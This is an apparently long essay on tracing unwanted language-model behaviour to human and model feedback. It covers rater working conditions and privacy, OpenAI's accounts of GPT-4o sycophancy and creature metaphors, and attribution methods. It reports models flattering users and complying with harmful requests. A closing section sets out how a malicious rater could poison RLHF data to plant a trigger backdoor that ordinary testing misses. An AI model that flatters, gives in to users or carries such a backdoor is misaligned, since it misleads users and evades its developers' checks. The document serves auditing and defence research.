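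A teacher model can pass on its preferences even when the student writes the training text. In on-policy distillation, the teacher supplies only the probabilities it would give to each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed between models this way too, in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. With this method, sharing a base model did not reliably help the transfer. An auditor who kept only the text would have the student's own writing and no record of the teacher's contribution.

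An auditor can also catch the trait by inspecting the trained model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits from the changes that training made to the student's weights, without access to the data. This supports the idea that inspecting the model can reveal traits hidden in the data, provided the auditor has both the base model and the weight changes.

Testing the teacher would be less reliable. When Tang and colleagues placed statements of a preference at the start of the teacher's training documents instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased as before but passed on much less of the bias. They conclude that anyone who wants to know what a teacher passes on must examine its training data as well as the preferences it expresses.

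None of these experiments tested human raters. A person and a model share no starting weights, so the explanation from Cloud and colleagues gives no reason to expect a rater's innocent-looking labels to carry a hidden trait. Transfer between different models slightly weakens that reassurance, although the teachers were still language models. The experiments do support recording the model behind each item, as Banerjee and Aarne want, and also that model's own training history. This information could go in the signal record, next to the entry for the checkpoint that wrote the answers about the wedding poem, though it would be wrong if a rater had secretly used a chatbot.

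## The view that this is a question of labour ethics

The rater behind R-5093 might want the wedding poem kept on file because the vendor may still owe them for the five minutes they spent labelling it. Many campaigners and researchers see data work mainly as a matter of fair pay, credit, consent and redress, a view that requires no argument about safety. Someone could accept all those claims and conclude that, because they are labour questions, nobody should present them as safety requirements.

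### Labour claims with and without a safety argument

Criticism of how data workers are treated is easy to find, and it does not depend on whether their labels are accurate. Germany's development agency, GIZ (2026), studied the conditions of data workers and content moderators, and the algorithms that manage them, in regions it considers absent from policy discussion about labour welfare. An essay on Just Tech, a platform of the US Social Science Research Council, describes AI's development as based on exploitation, with workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa earning less than $2 an hour. The Nation (2025) reported on a man who graded and rewrote AI answers for Google's products and spent a year classed as temporary, without paid leave.

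Raters need records to act on such complaints. A rater can't claim wages for unpaid waiting time without a log of the hours. To get credit, raters must be able to show what they worked on, which non-disclosure agreements often prevent. Consent requires knowing what the work is for, yet Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that the data vendor Mercor did not tell its contractors whose AI they were training.

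The second position has no well-known advocate, so this is a reconstruction. It holds that a rater's claim to sick pay should rest on the work itself, because a developer could answer a claim based on label quality with good test results, or by handing the work to a model. A safety rule would also give the records to auditors, who have no duty to use them on a rater's behalf, and would give vendors another reason to monitor the people they hire. The rule might also work less well if auditors had to settle pay disputes, since people who know how to look for a backdoor are probably not the right people to do that.

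The best-documented account of raters in the United States takes the opposite view. Its sponsors, a trade union and a campaign group, argue that developers must treat data workers as skilled workers to build safer AI. They may have a practical reason, because lawmakers who worry about AI might listen to an argument about safety after ignoring one about wages. Whether the argument is sound depends on what the workers reported.

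### What US data workers reported

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, part of the Communications Workers of America) and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents worked for 28 vendors at a median wage of $15 an hour. "Data workers" is a broader term than "raters", because some respondents compared or graded model answers while others wrote content or checked videos for safety.

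Sixty-nine per cent of them had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A third said they escalated or skipped tasks every week for lack of time. One rater described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, with no pay for extra time. Another had two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving and earned nothing if it didn't.

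The headline figure on training is that 87 per cent of respondents regularly received tasks for which they were not adequately trained, which counts everyone except the 13 per cent who answered "never". Twenty per cent said it happened several times a day and 26 per cent several times a week, so a little under half had the problem every week. Another 37 per cent said at least once a month, which stretches the meaning of "regularly". Only 15 per cent called their training highly effective.

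Respondents were also unsure how their employers judged them. Fourteen per cent found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, 50 per cent found them somewhat unclear and 36 per cent very unclear. A worker in Texas had to reach 97 per cent accuracy using guidance that didn't cover many of the answers being rated. Someone without business expertise marked down a business specialist's response, and managers advised the specialist to make up the loss by doing more tasks instead of appealing.

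The percentages may not hold for US raters in general. The organisers tested TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. They told people in the questionnaire that the results would inform policy and support efforts to build worker power. Anyone with a grievance had more reason to spend ten minutes on it. This matters less for descriptions of particular rules, such as the cap on paid time, because one reliable witness can establish that a rule exists.

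### From working conditions to model behaviour

The argument that connects labour conditions to safety has three steps. Rushed, poorly trained or confused raters give careless labels; careless labels produce a poor reward model; and a poor reward model teaches the language model to behave badly. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* provides evidence of these working conditions and plausible testimony for the first step, but it doesn't measure any of the three. Nobody compared the survey respondents' labels with a reference set or with the labels of people who had more time, and the survey did not examine a model.

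The report's summary states that workers' lack of control leads to "higher-risk AI systems", but its section on working conditions claims only that these conditions "could negatively impact" the quality of AI output. The evidence supports the weaker claim. A fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions cause 75 per cent of unusable work.

The closest thing to a documented change in the feedback is a policy change that the report attributes to Google. Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge. It then encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. Under the new policy, a physician and a layperson could reasonably label the same answer differently, although nobody has shown how often they did.

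Time pressure could also affect feedback even if no label is careless. If raters skip long or difficult tasks, those tasks may get fewer labels, or get them only from raters willing to rush. Each label's accuracy would then look normal, but the dataset would contain too little evidence on hard questions.

Random careless errors do less harm because they partly cancel out over thousands of labels, but errors do more harm if everyone in a hurry takes the same shortcut, such as choosing the answer that sounds more confident. An auditor couldn't find that fault by comparing raters, since all of them would share it. The time allowed for each task would be far more useful than the rater's ID. So if working conditions do affect how raters behave, that is a stronger reason to record those conditions than to record the raters' identities.

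Vendors could test the first link cheaply by randomly assigning raters five or fifteen minutes for the same comparisons, then checking both sets of labels against careful expert judgments. Some of the necessary data may already exist, because one respondent's employer tested raters every week with quality-control tasks. Experiments measuring how inconsistent labels affect reward models provide evidence on the second link, but they don't establish that low pay or short deadlines caused the inconsistency.

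Governments limit lorry drivers' hours partly for the drivers' sake and partly because tired drivers cause crashes, and a device in the cab records the driving time. The limit is both a labour rule and a safety rule. A limit on raters' hours could also be both, if someone showed that long hours for raters compromise safety, as crash data do for drivers. But the device also monitors the driver all day, and raters have similar reasons to worry about the monitoring a safety rule would require.

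### The workers' case against rater records

In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria against Scale AI, which runs the rating platform Outlier. According to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers that record workers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The research collective DiPLab found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole work session. Workers also had to submit identity documents and face video, and the complaints allege that the platform repeated these checks without explanation. Scale AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, and the claims in the complaints remain allegations.

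A vendor can put a pseudonymous ID on each label without checking raters' identities or monitoring their work. Stronger claims about the people behind the IDs require checks that give an auditor more assurance but leave raters with less privacy. To show that forty IDs belong to forty people, the vendor has to check identity documents, and to show that the same forty people did the work, it has to check again later. If it also wants to show that none of them used a chatbot, it has a reason to record their screens.

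The platform's incentives may undermine that assurance. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for DiPLab, said it offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. A person who worked for 16 of those hours without a break would have 4.8 minutes per task, so a vendor that verified that person's face every hour could still receive hurried work.

Raters also have reason to fear the scores that a rater record makes possible. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 31 per cent of respondents had been suspended, and 88 per cent of those went unpaid during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months and concluded, after a manager intervened, that an automated flag was the only cause. Platforms told another worker that they explain little about suspensions to avoid helping scammers. Platforms do need to catch dishonest raters, such as one contractor who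 chose bad answers on purpose, but they also suspend honest raters without explanation.

If a vendor scored raters by how often they agree with the majority, the one person who read the wedding poem properly would lose points for choosing the more honest answer. A rater who knows about the score may start guessing what others will choose, and the labels would then agree more without being any better. Auditors could avoid adding to this pressure if their terms of access barred the vendor from dismissing people over audit findings without a separate review.

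A rater record is also a record of opinions. A rater who lives under a government that jails its critics might compare two answers about the country's leader and choose the franker one. The police could learn little from the label alone, but with the ID and the identity record they would have a name and perhaps several hundred other judgments by the same person. Some projects ask raters to explain their choices in writing, and those explanations could identify someone even without the identity record. For prompts like these, the developer could remove the individual ID after checking the labels and keep only a group code, though this would make later investigation harder.

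### The Mercor breach

Raters' identity data can also leak. Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits specialists to train AI models for clients that have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On 2 April, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed a breach. Attackers had gained access to some of Mercor's systems by inserting malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source tool the company used.

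Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter dated 25 June to the people affected, later confirmed that an intruder who had access between 24 and 30 March downloaded contractors' personal information. The types of information are blanked out in the copy that Massachusetts published. Mercor offered two years of credit monitoring, which suggests that the stolen data would be useful to identity thieves, but the published copy doesn't establish that it included passports or face scans.

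The claims in court go much further. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by a law firm representing the plaintiffs, describes a complaint that cites reports of about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including Social Security numbers, and about 3 terabytes of video and identity-verification data. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Some plaintiffs also allege that the company monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor called the claims speculative and said it complies with the law.

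The number of people affected is clearer than what data was exposed. Mercor (2026) said publicly that the breach affected the sensitive information of "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that there was no evidence of fraudulent use. A breach list from the State of Indiana (2026) gives the total as 21,677 people. That is about one in 230 of Mercor's experts, but the small share doesn't make the breach much less serious for them. The total may also leave out people whom US law didn't require Mercor to notify.

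Nobody has reported that the thieves obtained a list linking named raters to individual preference labels, so the breach is better evidence about the danger of identity records and recorded interviews than about pseudonymous IDs. Mercor attributes the limited effect on its clients' information to many clients working on their own platforms. The same separation could protect raters. If the developer keeps the labels and the vendor keeps the names, a thief has to break into both to connect a person to an opinion. Vendors collect much of this identity data to vet and pay people, so dropping rater IDs from the training data would not have prevented the theft.

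### Records for an audit and records for redress

Separating raters' names from their labels suits an auditor, who can usually work with an ID such as R-5093, but it doesn't help a rater who wants back pay. The rater needs to know which company owes the money, and several contracts may separate that company from the developer. SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinationals, linked Google and Microsoft to 15 data-work vendors each. At GlobalLogic, at least seven subcontractors employ some of the raters.

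| Record | Use in an audit | Use in redress |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous ID on each label | Groups one rater's labels | Helps to show which tasks the rater completed |
| Guideline version | Separates a rater's error from a bad instruction | Helps a rater to contest a rejected task |
| Time allowed and time taken | Identifies hurried labels | Supports a claim for unpaid work |
| Pay, waiting time and unpaid training | Little | Establishes what the vendor owes |
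| Contract and chain of employers | Identifies the vendor | Identifies who must pay |
| Reason for a suspension | Helps to explain why someone's labels stop | Gives the rater something to appeal against |
| Contact details for the rater and a responsible manager | Rarely any | Allows payment, reinstatement or an apology |

A lawsuit over employment status requires still other evidence. Morse (2026), in *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*, reports a case in California on behalf of thousands of college students and others who trained AI models. They allege that a company classed them as independent contractors while controlling their assignments, pay and methods. A complete list of the workers' preference labels would show what they chose, but it would reveal very little about who controlled the work.

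The two purposes also call for different rights of access. An auditor can inspect the records without the rater seeing them, but a rater who wants to challenge a suspension or a missing payment has to see the relevant entries. Four Outlier workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and, according to noyb's complaints, none received an answer. A law that gave only auditors access to those files would satisfy a safety requirement without addressing the labour complaint.

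## Can an unwanted behaviour be traced without knowing who gave the feedback?

OpenAI has twice publicly explained how it traced an unwanted habit of its models to their training. These faults arose unintentionally, unlike those that researchers plant in an auditing game, and the investigators could consult the company's own records. They settled on a cause in both cases, and neither account names a rater.

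### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company could see the problem by Sunday 27 April, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

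The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and gives each a weight. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs data had probably made the flattery worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

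An invented example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives the honest answer about the wedding poem 7 points and the flattering answer 4, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal counts for a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 6.6 to 5. If it counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 6.5 to 6, even though no user has changed a vote. To find this fault, an investigator needs to know which signals the training run combined and how much each one counted, and a signal record should include both.

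Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers, who were experienced model designers, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged flattery, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company's standard tests looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release tracked flattery. The small number of users who tried the model in a comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and later said that was the wrong call. It knew who the doubters were and how much experience they had, so a better record of them would not have changed the decision.

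The users who clicked the buttons were raters too, since their clicks went into training. A record of account IDs might have shown whether a few heavy users supplied most of the thumbs ratings, which OpenAI did not disclose. But if people in general reward agreement, the same tendency would appear in nearly every account, and the IDs would add little. OpenAI also did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

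### The goblins

The second case involves a harmless habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

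The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where it occurred. ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, and one option was called Nerdy. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT. The part of the personality's instructions that OpenAI quotes asked for playful language but didn't mention creatures.

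The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. They matched answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't, and checked how each reward signal had scored the two groups. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited.

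The reward explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those elsewhere, since OpenAI had applied it only when the Nerdy instructions were present. The team tracked goblin mentions during training with and without those instructions and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI's explanation is that a habit learned under one condition can spread to others, especially when developers reuse a model's answers as training data. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins. When the developer fine-tunes a new model on those answers, that model becomes more likely to mention goblins. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had spread too, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

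OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after the first measurement, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. When employees tested that model in Codex, they saw the goblins at once, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them. Knowing the raters' names would not have shortened those four months, because OpenAI had the reward scores but had not yet compared them.

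### What the two accounts leave out

OpenAI traces the behaviour to the Nerdy reward but doesn't say who or what produced that reward. If it came from a reward model trained on people's preference labels, the rater record could show whether one person supplied most of the labels favouring creature metaphors or many raters independently preferred them. If it came from a language model that scored answers against a rubric, the useful records would be the model's version, the rubric's wording and who wrote it. OpenAI's statement that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors is consistent with either possibility.

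OpenAI could remove the reward without knowing why it favoured goblins, but the cause matters for the next reward. If raters had liked the creatures, new labels from the same people might favour dragons. If a model judge had scored the creatures highly, it might do so again under another rubric.

OpenAI also doesn't say how many datasets it audited or how much mentioning goblins raised an answer's score. A reward can favour creature words in three-quarters of datasets by a large or small margin. For GPT-4o, it didn't publish the weights of the reward signals or the number of people who clicked the buttons. Outsiders therefore can't repeat either investigation.

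The goblin case was also unusually easy because an investigator can search for the word "goblin", while flattery has no comparable marker to search for. Companies are more likely to publish an investigation that found the cause than one that didn't, so we can't infer much from two solved cases about how often signal records are enough.

### From the reward model back to the label

Once an investigator suspects a reward model, the next step is to find the labels that taught it the fault. Influence functions are the standard tool for this, because they estimate the effect of a single item without retraining the model. Min and colleagues apply them to preference labels with this formula:

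influence of label i = − g(trusted)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(i)

The term g(i) is the gradient of the loss for label i, a list with one number for each adjustable weight in the reward model. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The term g(trusted) is the same kind of list for a small set of comparisons whose labels the investigator trusts. The raised T means that the formula multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, after H⁻¹ has adjusted one of them. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. Where the loss curves sharply, the other labels constrain a weight tightly and one more label can't move it far, so the formula divides by the curvature.

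For example, a reward model might have a single weight, the number of points it awards for flattery. The investigator's trusted comparisons all favour honest answers, so the loss on them rises with the weight, and g(trusted) is 0.4. A rater chose the flattering answer about the wedding poem, so the loss on that label falls as the weight rises, and g(i) is −0.5. If H is 0.2, the influence is −(0.4 × −0.5) / 0.2, or +1. The positive sign means that giving this label more weight in training would make the model worse on the trusted comparisons. If the rater had chosen the honest answer, g(i) would have been +0.5 and the influence −1.

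In a dataset of 15,000 labels, counting this one twice would raise the trusted loss by only about one fifteen-thousandth. Because the effect is so small, influence scores are useful mainly for ranking labels, so that a person can read the most suspect ones first.

The calculation is hard for real reward models because they have so many weights. Min and colleagues trained about 42 million, so the full table H would have had around 1.8 quadrillion entries. They replaced it with an existing approximation and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. The compression took 11.1 hours for 100,000 labels, and computing all the influence scores then took 92 seconds. The formula also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true of large neural networks. The scores are therefore estimates, and the way to test them is to plant some bad labels and try to find them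 using the scores.

### A test with reversed labels

Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference dataset. In one experiment, they reversed 6.56 per cent of the labels to favour the longer answer. In another, they reversed 4.17 per cent to favour the more flattering answer, using scores from two language models to decide which one that was. They then trained reward models based on Meta's Llama 3 8B and ranked the labels by influence.

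The measure of success was AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen reversed label ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen untouched one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Fault | Labels reversed | Trusted comparisons | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for longer answers | 6.56% | 2,629 | 0.80 |
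| Preference for flattery | 4.17% | 171 | 0.711 |
| Preference for longer answers, with trusted comparisons from a different dataset | 6.56% | 145 | 0.620 |

Other methods, which score each label by the model's uncertainty or by its distance from the trusted examples, reached at most 0.616 for length and 0.585 for flattery. Influence functions did clearly better and used no information about the raters.

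An investigator would still have many labels to read. To catch 80 per cent of the reversed length labels, the method also had to flag about a third of the untouched ones. It flagged roughly 5,500 labels in total, of which one in seven was reversed. For flattery, it had to flag more than half of the dataset, and only about one in sixteen flagged labels was reversed.

Some of these false alarms were probably real faults, because the original labels were far from perfect. Min and colleagues also used the method to look for a preference for length in the original data, before they had reversed any labels. Four people, two of them co-authors, judged the 100 most suspect comparisons and 100 random ones without seeing the original labels. They disagreed with 47 of the suspect labels and 13 of the random ones, and called 15 of the suspect comparisons and 18 of the random ones ties. The 100 most suspect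 comparisons therefore contain a high share of questionable labels, but an auditor who deleted them all would also delete 38 that the judges thought correct.

The method depends heavily on the trusted comparisons. About 50 were enough for it to work nearly as well as it ever did, and an auditor could write or check that many by hand. But the comparisons have to resemble the training data, as the fall to 0.620 shows, and they have to express the right standard. When Min and colleagues used trusted comparisons in which the longer answer was the better one, the AUC for length fell to 0.202 because the method began flagging the honest labels as suspect.

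Correcting the labels can reproduce the same bias. Reversing the most suspect tenth or so of the labels and retraining the reward model raised its accuracy on trusted comparisons with short winning answers from 50 to 64 per cent. On comparisons where the longer answer should have won, accuracy fell from 45 to 38 per cent. Whoever chooses the 50 trusted comparisons therefore has more influence over the outcome than almost any rater, so an auditor has good reason to ask who chose them.

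*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require an auditor to decide in advance what to look for, as building a set of trusted comparisons does. A sparse autoencoder reduces the differences between the two answers in each pair to 32 features, and a language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". A regression that controls for answer length then shows which features predict the rater's choice.

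Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets and found that raters could favour a behaviour in one dataset and penalise it in another. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's dataset, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Relabelling the harmful LMArena examples improved safety on a standard benchmark for reward models by 37 per cent without reducing general performance, and it required no information about individual voters. However, the features recovered only about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict, so some unwanted behaviours could still go undetected. The method also excludes questions with objectively correct answers, so it would miss raters who reward confident mistakes in arithmetic.

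### From the label to the final model

Min and colleagues studied reward models, not the language models that users talk to. An auditor who wants to trace a mention of a goblin in a language model's answer back to a label also has to work out how reinforcement learning with the reward model changed the language model.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether the standard methods can trace an unwanted behaviour to the training answers that reinforced it. He taught a small model to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word. A few written examples started the habit, and a bonus reward then strengthened it early in reinforcement learning. He knew which of the model's training answers had received the bonus, so he could check whether the methods found them.

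The methods seemed to work at first, with results more than four times better than chance. But a crude control that ranked training steps only by how much they changed the model, without reference to frobnitz, did as well or better in two of three runs. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model learns only from groups of answers whose rewards differ, and the bonus made them differ. The methods had found the steps at which the model learned something, but could not identify which answers had taught it the word.

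When Nautiyal looked at individual answers and corrected for how fluent they were, the results changed from run to run. For one trained model, a method scored 0.624 on one batch of generated answers and 0.526 on the next, where 0.5 is chance. Yet in an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the bonus answers reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers changed nothing. This is one researcher's work on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and he analysed newly generated answers because he had not kept the text of the originals. Still, it suggests that a simple comparison like OpenAI's, which checked how each reward had scored answers with and without the word, may be more dependable for now than gradient calculations.

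Direct preference optimisation avoids the problem because it trains the language model directly on the labels. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, relied on this to trace a naturally occurring fault in OLMo 2, an open model whose developer publishes its training data. After preference training, the model complied with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless condition, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 such prompts, it gave a harmful response 7.63 per cent of the time, whereas before that training it almost never did.

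The researchers looked for the cause in the model's internal activity. For each of the 378,341 preference pairs, they fed both answers to the model as it was before preference training. They subtracted its average activity on the rejected answer from its average activity on the accepted one, which gave a direction in which the pair pushes the model. They calculated a similar direction for the unwanted behaviour, from refusal to compliance, and ranked the pairs by how closely the two directions matched. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused.

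Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model to check. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs cut the harmful response rate to 2.86 per cent, and reversing their labels instead cut it to 1.66 per cent. Removing 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.67 per cent. This is better evidence than OpenAI's accounts, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and watched the behaviour change. The investigation also succeeded without rater records, since GPT-4o, not a person, had graded all the answers against a rubric.

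### When every item looks innocent

A search for the training items that caused an unwanted behaviour can also fail because no such items exist. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. They asked the model factual questions that it could answer correctly, told it that it was wrong, and counted how often it agreed. The rate rose from 12 to 32 per cent during preference training.

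Among about 260,000 training pairs, the researchers found 11 in which a user made a factual correction, and none of the accepted answers in those pairs gave in to a mistaken user. They used Xiao and Aranguri's ranking method to remove up to 60,000 pairs, but this had little effect on the behaviour. The lean towards agreement was spread across too many pairs to isolate in a manageable set.

The behaviour could be traced through the record of which models had written the answers. For nearly half of the pairs, the developers had taken the accepted answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small one, assuming that the larger model writes better. The large model also gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained a new model on these pairs alone, it gave in 35 per cent of the time. When they swapped the accepted and rejected answers, the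 rate fell to 0.6 per cent. Across 15 such experiments with different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in how often the trained model gave in.

The researchers wanted to make the same calculation for Tülu 3, another open model, but its published data don't specify which model wrote each answer, so they had to generate new answers and train on those instead. This is a documented case of a missing source record stopping an investigation, the kind of failure that advocates of rater records warn about. However, the missing entry was the name of a model, which belongs in the signal record. Human choices played no part in the fault, because the developers had fixed the winner of each pair in advance.

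Xiao and Aranguri also grouped their results by source. The OLMo 2 answers came from 20 different models, some of which were over-represented among the top 3,000 suspect pairs relative to their share of the data. Removing every pair that contained an answer from the four most over-represented models cut the harmful response rate to 1.17 per cent, an 85 per cent reduction and the best result in the study. But those four models had written the accepted answers in about 92,600 pairs, so this removed at least three times as much data as the experiment with 30,000 pairs. The study also did not test removing four models chosen at random. Removing data by source can therefore help, but it is unclear whether it is more efficient than removing individual pairs.

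### Adding up influence by rater

A human rater could also be such a unit. To a first approximation, the effect of giving slightly more weight to a group of labels is the sum of the effects of doing so for each label. An investigator who knows which rater supplied each label can therefore add up the influence scores for each person's labels. Min and colleagues couldn't have done this with Anthropic's data, which have no rater IDs.

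The closest attempt was a simulation with two invented raters. Alice is an expert who has time to label only 432 pairs, while Bob labels thousands but gives too much weight to some qualities and too little to others. Influence scores measured against Alice's labels showed which of Bob's choices pulled the reward model away from her standard. Using those scores to adjust Bob's weights improved his agreement with her by 15.8 per cent, from about 73 per cent. The simulation assumed that both raters would give an answer the same marks for correctness or verbosity and differ only in how they weighted them, an assumption that wouldn't hold so neatly for real raters.

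Movva and colleagues provide some evidence that real raters have personal habits that a record would reveal. One of their datasets identifies the rater behind each choice. They learned each rater's preferences separately from a few examples, which improved their predictions of that rater's other choices. They did this to personalise models, but an auditor could use the same calculation to find the rater who rewards flattery.

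The following numbers are invented. A model has started to flatter its users, and an investigator has calculated the influence of 4,000 labels from five raters, using 50 trusted comparisons that favour honest answers. A positive total means that a rater's labels pushed the model towards flattery. The table shows two possible results.

| Rater | Labels | Total influence if one rater has the habit | Total influence if all raters share it |
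|---|---|---|---|
| R-5093 | 800 | +96 | +31 |
| R-6120 | 800 | +11 | +8 |
| R-2284 | 800 | −14 | +22 |
| R-7741 | 800 | +9 | +12 |
| R-3306 | 800 | −2 | +27 |
| All five | 4,000 | +100 | +100 |

Without the IDs, the investigator sees only the last row, which is the same in both cases, and so can't tell which remedy is needed. If only R-5093 has the habit, the developer can review that person's labels and leave the guidelines alone. If everyone has it, the cause is more likely to be the guidelines, the answers raters had to choose from or a general human preference for agreement, and replacing R-5093 would achieve almost nothing. Without knowing which case applies, an investigator could often still repair the model by removing the most suspect labels, but would have to guess how to prevent the same problem in the next batch.

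Adding up each rater's scores also makes a weak method stronger. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.711 means that reversed labels score on average about 0.8 standard deviations higher than the rest, which is too small a difference to show that any single label was reversed. If a rater with 825 labels, the average per rater for InstructGPT, wrongly chose the flattering answer in a tenth of them, those choices would raise the rater's total by about 65 standard deviations of a single score, while chance would typically move it by about 29. The increase would be a little more than twice the typical chance variation, or more than four times if the rater did this in a fifth of cases.

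With 40 raters, one can be expected to reach twice the usual variation by luck, so a total that high is weak evidence. The totals also mean little unless the raters judged similar prompts. A bad set of trusted comparisons could cast suspicion on the wrong rater as well as misrank some labels. If the 50 comparisons came from someone who thought every kind word was flattery, the most tactful rater might have the highest total.

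For these reasons, a total justifies reading someone's labels but is a poor basis for dismissing them. If the labels raise a question, the vendor can ask R-5093 about it without passing on that person's name.

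## How much feedback a malicious rater would have to control

Suppose R-5093 chose the flattering answer to the wedding poem on purpose, hoping to change the model. R-5093 has passed the vendor's screening and doesn't need to break into anything, because the developer pays for these labels and trains on them. Whether the plan could work depends on how many labels it takes and whether one person or a small group could supply that many.

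A malicious rater has less power than someone who controls the whole dataset. The vendor chooses the rater's tasks, the developer's model usually writes the answers, and honest raters may outvote the malicious one if several judge the same pair. Rando and Tramèr assume an attacker with fewer constraints, who writes the prompts as well as judging the answers, as Anthropic's raters did, and whose labels nobody checks. This attacker wants to plant a backdoor so that the model complies with any harmful request containing the trigger but still refuses those without it.

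### The experiment with Anthropic's harmlessness data

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack with existing data instead of hiring raters. They took about 42,500 comparisons in which Anthropic's raters had judged harmlessness, and altered a random share to match what the attacker would have submitted. They then trained reward models on this data, using the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmless answer higher.

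| Share of comparisons altered | Ordinary prompts, 7B | Prompts with the trigger, 7B | Prompts with the trigger, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Averaged over the two model sizes, altering 212 comparisons, or 0.5 per cent of the total, cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from about 75 to 44 per cent. (The paper once gives this share as 0.05 per cent, but it also gives 4,253 comparisons as 10 per cent, which implies 0.5.) Accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed whatever share was altered, so a developer who tested the reward model in the usual way would have noticed nothing wrong.

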